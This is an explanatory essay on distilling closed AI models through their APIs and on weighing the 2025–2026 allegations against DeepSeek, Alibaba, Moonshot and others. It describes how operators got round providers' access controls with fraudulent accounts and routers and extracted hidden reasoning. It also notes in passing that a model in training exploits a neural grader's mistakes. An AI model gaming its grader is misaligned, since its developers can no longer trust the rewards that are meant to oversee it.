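# Distillation of closed reasoning models through their APIs, and the problem of proving a model's lineage

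## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to make smaller and cheaper models that keep much of a large model's ability, and most of this work is routine. Disputes begin when the two models belong to different companies and the teacher's owner has forbidden the practice. OpenAI, for example, accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models despite such a ban. Distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules is called unauthorized distillation. Whether it happened depends on the student's lineage, meaning the models and data from which its developer made it, including any teachers. Evidence for or against a claimed lineage is called provenance evidence.

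### Language models and their training

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to continue a text. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen models or Meta's Llama models, and run or retrain it on their own machines. The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer. Outsiders use the model through a chat product or an API, which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive the model's output. API customers can send any prompt they like, but *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023)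 points out that they cannot see the training data, the architecture or the next-token probabilities.

Training starts with a long phase of next-token prediction on web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model. Two kinds of further training usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example texts. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely.

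*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model of that name, gives a clear example of reinforcement learning. An experimental model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a simple rule rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, yet its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

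Its answers also grew much longer during the same training. A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer, and a reasoning trace is a record of one chain of thought, in full or as a summary. DeepSeek released R1 with its traces visible. Companies with closed reasoning models typically obscure the full chain from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

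### From prompts to a student

Little is public about how companies distill closed models, but academic groups have documented the same process with open-weight teachers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) gives the most thorough account, reporting more than 1,000 controlled experiments on a pipeline for training reasoning models.

*OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* first tested 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions for use as prompts. Some of the questions were written by people on forums and some by language models. Drawing on one or two good sources worked better than mixing sixteen. The paper then kept the questions that looked hard, because a cheap model rated them difficult or a model answered them at length.

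Next they asked the teacher for 16 separate answers to each question. Surprisingly, none of the methods they tried for removing bad answers clearly beat training on everything. At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues had filtered their own data more strictly. They sampled several responses per prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks.

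The last step is supervised fine-tuning of the student on the collected text. Guha and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 1.2 million examples. DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion weights, with two or three passes over its 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. Those examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so the set held about 4.3 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3. A paying API customer could collect a set of that size, which is a large part of why closed-model developers worry.

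QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored well above it on several benchmarks. The strongest model available at a given date is therefore not necessarily the most likely teacher.

### The loss, and what text leaves out

Fine-tuning changes the student's weights so as to lower a single number, the loss. Take a prompt $x$ and a teacher's response made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each position the student computes a probability for the token that the teacher in fact produced, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

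$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, $q_\theta$ is the probabilities it computes with them, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Training averages this loss over the whole dataset. A teacher token contributes about 0.1 if the student gives it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gives it 0.01, so most of the loss comes from tokens the student was unlikely to choose. The loss excludes prompt tokens, and *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, describes this masking as part of the standard method.

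This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning on any text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced the method for machine translation. It replaced the human translations in the training set with the teacher's and left the training step unchanged. The code for a distillation run can therefore be the same as the code for a run on human writing.

An older form of distillation uses much more than text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Carried over to language, with $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $V$ for the vocabulary, the loss becomes

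$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This loss becomes the text-only loss if the teacher's probabilities are replaced with 1 for the token it emitted and 0 for every other token. That replacement discards information about how the teacher generalizes. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that, given a picture of a BMW, assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". In one experiment they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the student predict "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned about them only from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

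A text-only API doesn't return the teacher's probabilities, so the student can't be trained to match them word by word. Kim and Rush's results suggest that the student's developer loses less by this than the formulas imply. They trained each student on a single translation per sentence, which on average carried 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German–English measurements. Their small student still roughly matched a much larger teacher, and for English to German this worked better than matching probabilities word by word. They also note that samples drawn from the teacher can estimate the loss over its full distribution of texts, so asking for 16 answers per question recovers some of what one answer leaves out, but requires more queries.

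Training on text also has the practical advantage of working between any two models. Methods that match probabilities need a teacher and student with the same vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes. With text, a developer can train a Qwen-based student on Claude's answers, and nothing in the student's architecture or vocabulary will show that Claude was the teacher.

### Four uses of a teacher

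The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's final answers. A second method adds the teacher's reasoning traces, so that the student also learns to write out the working. Both methods put the teacher's text into the training set, where an investigator with access to the files could in principle find it.

Data cleaning is harder to classify, because it covers both selecting text and rewriting it. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, rate the difficulty of coding questions. They also had GPT-4.1-mini answer mathematics and science questions, but only to identify and keep the questions that drew the longest answers. The answers in the final training set came from QwQ-32B, so the OpenAI models helped select the data but wrote none of the text the student learned to reproduce. By contrast, Guo and colleagues had V3 polish traces from R1-Zero before R1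 trained on them, so V3's wording went into the training set. A model can also write the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a company post accusing three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, mentions generating tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks as one purpose of collecting Claude's output. Claude's text would then appear in the student's training data as questions rather than answers.

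The fourth use is grading. During reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts and another model scores them, or scores pairs of answers from which the developer trains a separate reward model. DeepSeek used V3 in the second way. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores clearly differed. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter commentary on Anthropic's post. A grader passes on its standards only through scores, so someone who read all of the student's training text might find no trace of the grader. Under a narrow definition of distillation, grading would not count, because the student never trains on the grader's text.

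Some methods use the teacher's responses without training the student on them directly. In one that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a second model learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. The student trains on its own responses and is rewarded when the second model cannot tell the difference.

### Ordinary and permitted distillation

None of this is improper in itself. Anthropic's post calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method and says that leading AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek did so when it trained the six small models on R1's data. The Frontier Model Forum lists other reasons to distill, including making models small enough to run on a phone or laptop and adapting them to a field such as the life sciences. It also counts distillation from an open model as authorized if the model's licence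 allows it, and much academic work is done on that basis. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that even the joint advisory three US agencies issued in September 2026 against several Chinese developers stressed that the technique is legitimate. An accusation therefore has to establish which model was distilled and whether the terms allowed it, as well as that distillation took place.

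### History before 2024

*KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Bucilua and colleagues, who compressed a large model by training a smaller one on data the large model had labelled. One party owned both models in that case, but Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an outsider could copy a model through a paid service. They set up their own models on Amazon's and BigML's platforms and then copied them by sending queries. A logistic regression (a simple classifier) with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknown numbers, and each reply that includes a confidence value gives one equation, so about $d+1$ queries suffice. One Amazon model took 650 queries and the largest BigML example took 4,013, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the confidence values were hidden, the copies still agreed with the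 originals on more than 99% of inputs, but making them took up to 100 times as many queries. Nobody recovers the billions of weights in a language model by solving equations like these, but the finding that hiding probabilities increases the number of queries needed without preventing copying has held up better.

Training language models this way became cheap and popular in 2023. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand 175 human-written examples into 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them for under $100. The team restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003's output to develop competing models. Weeks later, LMSYS released *Vicuna* (2023), a LLaMA model fine-tuned for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted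 to the website ShareGPT. Koala and GPT4All were trained in a similar way around the same time. Researchers soon disagreed about how much such student models gained from their teachers.

Gudibande and colleagues built a comparable dataset without using OpenAI's API, drawing on ShareGPT, two public chat servers, and a published collection of ChatGPT answers. A student model trained this way has ChatGPT as its teacher, but OpenAI's account records would contain no evidence of it.

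### The provenance problem

In a training file, a worked solution is a sequence of tokens with no label of origin, whether a closed model or a mathematics student wrote it. After training, only the weights remain, so anyone who wants to know where the model came from has to infer it from the model's behaviour or from records that someone else holds.

That inference is harder to make because the web already contains a great deal of AI output. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek pretrained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. This account of its own data suits the accused company, but it is quite possible, since people had been posting ChatGPT conversations in bulk since at least early 2023. Resemblance to an OpenAI model is therefore not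 enough to show whether the resemblance came from an API campaign or a web crawl.

Many students also have more than one teacher, or a teacher that was itself a student. In R1's case, for example, R1-Zero produced traces, V3 rewrote them, and an early version of R1 trained on the result. After a round of reinforcement learning, that version generated 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model again, this time on those examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning produced R1. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the small Qwen and Llama students on the same examples. Other developers have since built their own models from one of these students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. If OpenAI text did reach V3 through the web, every model in this line has some OpenAI output in its ancestry, even if its developers never sent OpenAI a prompt.

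Public datasets spread these ties further. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes several training sets that contain R1's reasoning traces and examines how they depend on one another. An earlier release by Guha and colleagues, for instance, took 600,000 of its million examples from another group's collection. An honest developer who downloads such a dataset may be unable to name every teacher model whose outputs it contains.

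## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as a model anyone could download. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. By the end of the month, OpenAI, Microsoft and a White House official had all suggested that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI repeated the allegation in a memo to Congress in February 2026. Outsiders have only a few sentences from the accusers and a long technical paper from DeepSeek to judge it by, because they can't see the accusers' account records or DeepSeek's training files.

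### January 2025

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the strongest allegation. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not say what the evidence was. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the claim in Fortune on 29 January.

Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, supplied the one concrete observation. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers had noticed in 2024 that people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation, and the two companies began investigating. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI started raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out.

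Later accounts of the allegation are firmer. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington policy institute, says OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". He added that DeepSeek itself had described using "external data" to improve the model. If he meant the R1 paper, that is a stretch, because the paper describes training data from outside the reinforcement learning run but names R1-Zero, V3 and human annotators as its sources.

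### The memo of 12 February 2026

OpenAI addressed its memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to The Mainstream's *OpenAI alleges DeepSeek copied its AI models, raises concerns with US lawmakers*, DeepSeek was expected to release a stronger model around the Lunar New Year, and OpenAI wanted the committee to have an "updated assessment of its evolving distillation tactics" before the release. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in how legislators would see the new model. That is a reason to read the memo's wording closely, though it doesn't make the memo wrong.

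Most of OpenAI's factual allegations are in two sentences quoted in a Reuters report carried by The News. OpenAI says it has observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions and reaching models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. It also says DeepSeek employees wrote code to access US models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". FDD also mentions unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services.

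Neither sentence gives a date, a number of accounts or a volume of text. The sentence about code refers to US models in general, so it may cover other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI does not explain there whether it read the purpose, "for distillation", in the code or inferred it from the pattern of requests.

According to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, the memo concerns training for R1's successor, and FDD describes conduct that continued over the year after R1's release. DeepSeek could not have used anything it collected in that year to train R1. Microsoft's observation from 2024 is still the relevant one for R1.

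DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic made similar accusations later that month, and the US advisory of September 2026 also named DeepSeek, as eSecurity Planet reported.

### Three claims in one

The allegation combines three claims that need different evidence:

- **Access:** people linked to DeepSeek queried OpenAI's models in breach of its rules.
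- **Training:** DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs.
- **Performance:** those outputs explain why R1 is so good.

OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek is trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities covers the claims that DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs, trained on them, and benefited from doing so. Proof of one claim doesn't establish the next. A company can collect outputs and never train on them, or train on them and gain little. It can also train on OpenAI text without using OpenAI's API, if the text is on the web.

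### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek's fullest answer is its description of how it made R1. The central exhibit is R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero's reward as the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer or ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score reasoning tasks, because a model in training tends to find and exploit a neural grader's mistakes. According to the paper's account, then, no OpenAI model graded R1-Zero's attempts. None was needed to supply the mathematics answers either, since the questions came from competitions held before 2023.

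DeepSeek also reported, from its own data, that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over R1-Zero's training run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. A model fine-tuned on someone else's reasoning traces would probably have used such words often from the start.

R1's training was more complicated. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples. These began as R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says V3 did the final polishing but doesn't name the model that did the earlier rewriting, which may also have been V3. For the 200,000 general examples it used later, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's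 fine-tuning data.

DeepSeek concedes that V3's web data contained some text generated by OpenAI models. It denies only that it "intentionally" included synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, and says that all the data in that phase came from web crawling.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team added details about its training data in response to reviewers. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, though its base model would have absorbed whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

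The reviewers may have had some of the data as well. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the team uploaded its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data as an attachment during review. In the same passage, the team promises a public release, but in the January 2026 version the address is still the placeholder "xxx". Even a complete attachment would have been limited evidence, because reviewers can't confirm that the files they receive are the ones a company used.

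### Access: probably true

OpenAI and Microsoft are partners, so their statements are not fully independent. But they describe similar conduct at different times, and each company had records that could show it. Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) relies largely on the American companies' own reports, however, so her view is an informed assessment of the accusers' evidence rather than additional evidence.

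Some of the best evidence that DeepSeek had access to OpenAI's models is in the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek used GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers on two benchmarks and GPT-4o to label answers as safe or unsafe. According to the paper, o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China, so DeepSeek took o1's scores on the main benchmarks from official reports. Yet the paper's safety results include o1's performance on 1,120 questions that DeepSeek had written itself, so somebody must have put those questions to o1.

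This shows that DeepSeek had some form of access to OpenAI's models, though whether that access was allowed depends on the terms and on who held the account. But it also means that OpenAI should expect traffic linked to DeepSeek even if DeepSeek never distilled anything, because developers routinely test their models against competitors'.

OpenAI could probably tell from its logs whether the accounts were used for benchmarking or distillation. A benchmark run sends a fixed list of questions, or pairs of answers for judging, while a distillation run sends many varied prompts and collects long answers. Microsoft's description of "large amounts" of data sounds more like distillation, but without a figure it is hard to say how much more. The memo's description of disguised requests makes a breach of access rules likely, but outsiders have only OpenAI's claim about who was behind the accounts.

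### Training: possible, and half admitted

There is little dispute that V3 was trained on some output from OpenAI's models, at least by accident. DeepSeek accepts that such text reached V3's pretraining data through the web. V3 sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, which could result equally from this accidental exposure or from deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers.

The public evidence that DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs is circumstantial. The 2024 observation falls in the period when DeepSeek was developing V3 and R1. People rarely disguise requests and automate the collection of responses unless they have a use for them, and OpenAI says the use was distillation. I don't think this evidence is negligible, but it doesn't show what happened to the text after it left OpenAI's servers.

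DeepSeek's denials don't rule out distillation. They cover R1's reasoning examples and the end of V3's pretraining, but not grading or V3's fine-tuning data, some of which went into R1's 200,000 general examples. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting on the memo for Reuters, describe distillation as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers. A company could do that on a large scale and still truthfully say it had copied no reasoning examples. According to R1's published recipe, V3 does the judging, but outsiders can't check that either.

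OpenAI's logs contain the exact text its models sent out, so an investigator who also had DeepSeek's training files could test the allegation directly by searching them for that text. Finding long passages sent to accounts linked to DeepSeek in R1's fine-tuning data would come close to proving that R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs. If the search found no matches, DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's models to grade R1's answers, or heavily rewritten their outputs before training on them.

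### What there was to copy from o1

DeepSeek could not have obtained o1's chain of thought simply by asking for it. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article on R1's release, points out that o1 hid its reasoning steps while R1 shows them. An ordinary API customer received o1's final answer, usually with a tidy explanation, but not the false starts and corrections that preceded it.

A developer could still have fine-tuned on the explanations in those answers, used the final answers as reference answers in reinforcement learning, or discarded questions that were too easy for o1. But none of this would teach a student model to search for a solution over thousands of tokens, the ability that set R1 apart from V3. OpenAI's older models did write out their working, but GPT-4o scored only 9.3% on AIME 2024, so imitating it is a poor explanation for R1's 79.8%.

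The argument from hidden reasoning is weaker than it appears because hiding is imperfect. If someone at DeepSeek had extracted even a modest number of o1's real traces, they could have mattered a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that fine-tuning on a few thousand cold-start examples alone raised V3's base model from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek says those examples came from R1-Zero, and there is no public evidence that they came from o1.

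### Performance: weakly supported

R1-Zero is the main evidence against the claim that R1's performance comes from OpenAI's outputs. The scores below, all from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, compare R1-Zero with V3 and the finished R1.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
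| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, % preferred) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

If DeepSeek has described R1-Zero's training truthfully, R1-Zero had almost all of R1's mathematical ability without any fine-tuning on anyone's text. It also did better than R1 on the science questions. The later training stages greatly improved programming, instruction following and general writing. Any OpenAI text in the reused V3 data would most likely have helped with the last two, which were not what made R1 famous.

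All of this depends on DeepSeek's honesty about R1-Zero, but outsiders can check some of it because DeepSeek released the model's weights. R1-Zero's output mixes Chinese with English and is hard to read, and the model follows instructions badly. A model trained on ChatGPT's polished answers would be unlikely to write like that.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment to address the suspicion that reasoning traces had leaked into the base model. It took Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, and gave it about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, a newer set of questions, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So reinforcement learning can produce substantial gains in a model that cannot have been trained on o1's output. The experiment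 doesn't show that it could produce all of R1's gains, since R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. Nor does it rule out that the base model's training data included text from OpenAI's earlier models.

OpenAI's influence is more likely to be found in V3's base model. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the developers credit V3's pretraining on mathematics and code with giving it abilities that reinforcement learning could build on. Solutions written by OpenAI's models and posted on the web may have contributed to those abilities. But V3's data ended in July 2024, before o1's release. Other developers were also crawling much the same web, so those solutions can't explain much of DeepSeek's lead over them.

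Independent reproductions of R1 support DeepSeek's case, but only those that start from a base model and apply reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards are relevant. Many projects inspired by R1 instead fine-tuned a model on R1's own traces, which shows that the traces are good training data but not how R1 itself was trained. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other labs' replications suggested its recipe was good enough to work without them.

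That reading seems fair, though the evidence comes from a much smaller model. When DeepSeek applied its method to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model fine-tuned on R1's outputs reached 72.6%. The first result supports the method but doesn't show that it would bring a model with V3's 671 billion weights to R1's results. The gap between the two scores also shows why a developer might want to train on a stronger model's traces.

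The reproductions have almost no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. They can show that a developer didn't need those outputs to get good results, but the developer might have used them anyway to save time or to improve its model's general answers.

DeepSeek's costs are also a poor guide to whether it distilled OpenAI's models. FDD treats the allegation as contradicting DeepSeek's low reported costs, because Western models may have done part of the work. DeepSeek puts R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 together at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes the pretraining of V3, on which everything else was built, so the figure would be low even without help from OpenAI. Generating the fine-tuning data accounts for only about $10,000 of it, so buying that text from OpenAI would have saved very little computing. Any real saving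 would have been in research time.

Toner takes a similar view of Chinese AI development as a whole. She thinks distillation probably helps somewhat, though public information doesn't show how much, and is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The case that distillation is the main reason for R1's performance is even weaker, because the model's most striking results have a published explanation that other groups have partly reproduced, and OpenAI has not publicly shown which of its outputs, if any, DeepSeek used.

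## Later allegations by AI companies and US agencies

OpenAI's memo to Congress contained almost no figures. Anthropic published its allegations about eleven days later, and by September 2026 it had attributed more than 150 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) to Alibaba alone. Google, three US agencies and two congressional committees made related accusations during the year. Nearly all the published numbers come from the accusers' account records.

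### February 2026

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so this traffic would have broken its rules whatever the companies did with the answers.

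Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), and sometimes from what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It says that in DeepSeek's case, accounts with shared payment methods sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and metadata led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, it says metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

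The case against MiniMax is also based on metadata, but Anthropic adds that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans and that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The sudden move is good evidence that one operator controlled many accounts, but weaker evidence of who the operator was, since many customers switch to a new model on its first day.

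Anthropic published none of the underlying records. It reported that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The figure of 24,000 accounts may therefore include many that a reseller ran and several customers shared.

Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract its models' reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is inconsistent about whom Google blamed. Its introduction says that Google did not explicitly identify the actors, but a later passage says that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities with high confidence. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* also says that Google blamed Chinese companies. Google's figure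 is best read as evidence that somebody tried to extract reasoning on a fairly large scale.

### Anthropic's later counts

In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), put the Alibaba figure at over 151 million for May to July and extended the charges to seven companies. The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. If the June figure was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June.

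| Company | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges | Conduct alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning to fine-tune Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Passing customers' requests to Claude and keeping some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Passing customers' requests to Claude and collecting its reasoning |
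| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Collecting and cleaning reasoning, and using Claude as a grader |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its own customers' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | not stated | not stated | Buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | not stated | not stated | Reselling access to Claude through a shell company to harvest exchanges |

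Comparing the totals directly is misleading because they cover very different periods. Alibaba's total is more than twelve times DeepSeek's, but it covers about 92 days, compared with 14 for DeepSeek. The daily average was roughly 860,000 exchanges for DeepSeek and 1.6 million for Alibaba.

The exchanges also served different purposes. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek showed some customers Claude's answers while letting them believe that a Kimi or DeepSeek model had written them, and that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the relayed exchanges, but any it did not save may only have served customers. That would still be a serious breach and would deceive the customers, but it wouldn't be distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its training systems, and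 the report does not separate such uses in its totals.

Anthropic's most far-reaching allegation is that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This is a claim about training data as well as access. The report describes a pipeline that turned Claude's reasoning into a format suitable for fine-tuning, but doesn't explain how Anthropic learned which models Alibaba trained on the result.

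Anthropic may have learned about the training from the conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data. A developer who asks a closed model for help with training code lets the model's owner see that code. Records of these conversations could be much better evidence of training than a count of requests, but Anthropic has not published them.

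The inference about MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic argues that MiniMax set up its reselling service to harvest exchanges, and part of its evidence is that the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A reseller interested only in profit might well leave out Chinese models too, because customers in China don't need a middleman to reach them.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

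### OpenAI's charge against Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI described a much smaller campaign. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched one extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

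The operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce reasoning that the company hides. Four prompts per user is far fewer than the roughly 850 exchanges per account per day at Alibaba's alleged peak, when about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of a campaign's importance. DeepSeek reported large gains from a few thousand reasoning examples, and 16,000 genuine traces from a stronger model could be more useful to a developer than millions of routine answers.

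OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it is unclear whether the rest was related. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with" distillation, which leaves open whether anyone trained a model on the text.

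### The agencies' advisory and its dates

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from US models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also make a far stronger claim than Anthropic had made in February, that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development and not a supplement to it. They base this claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

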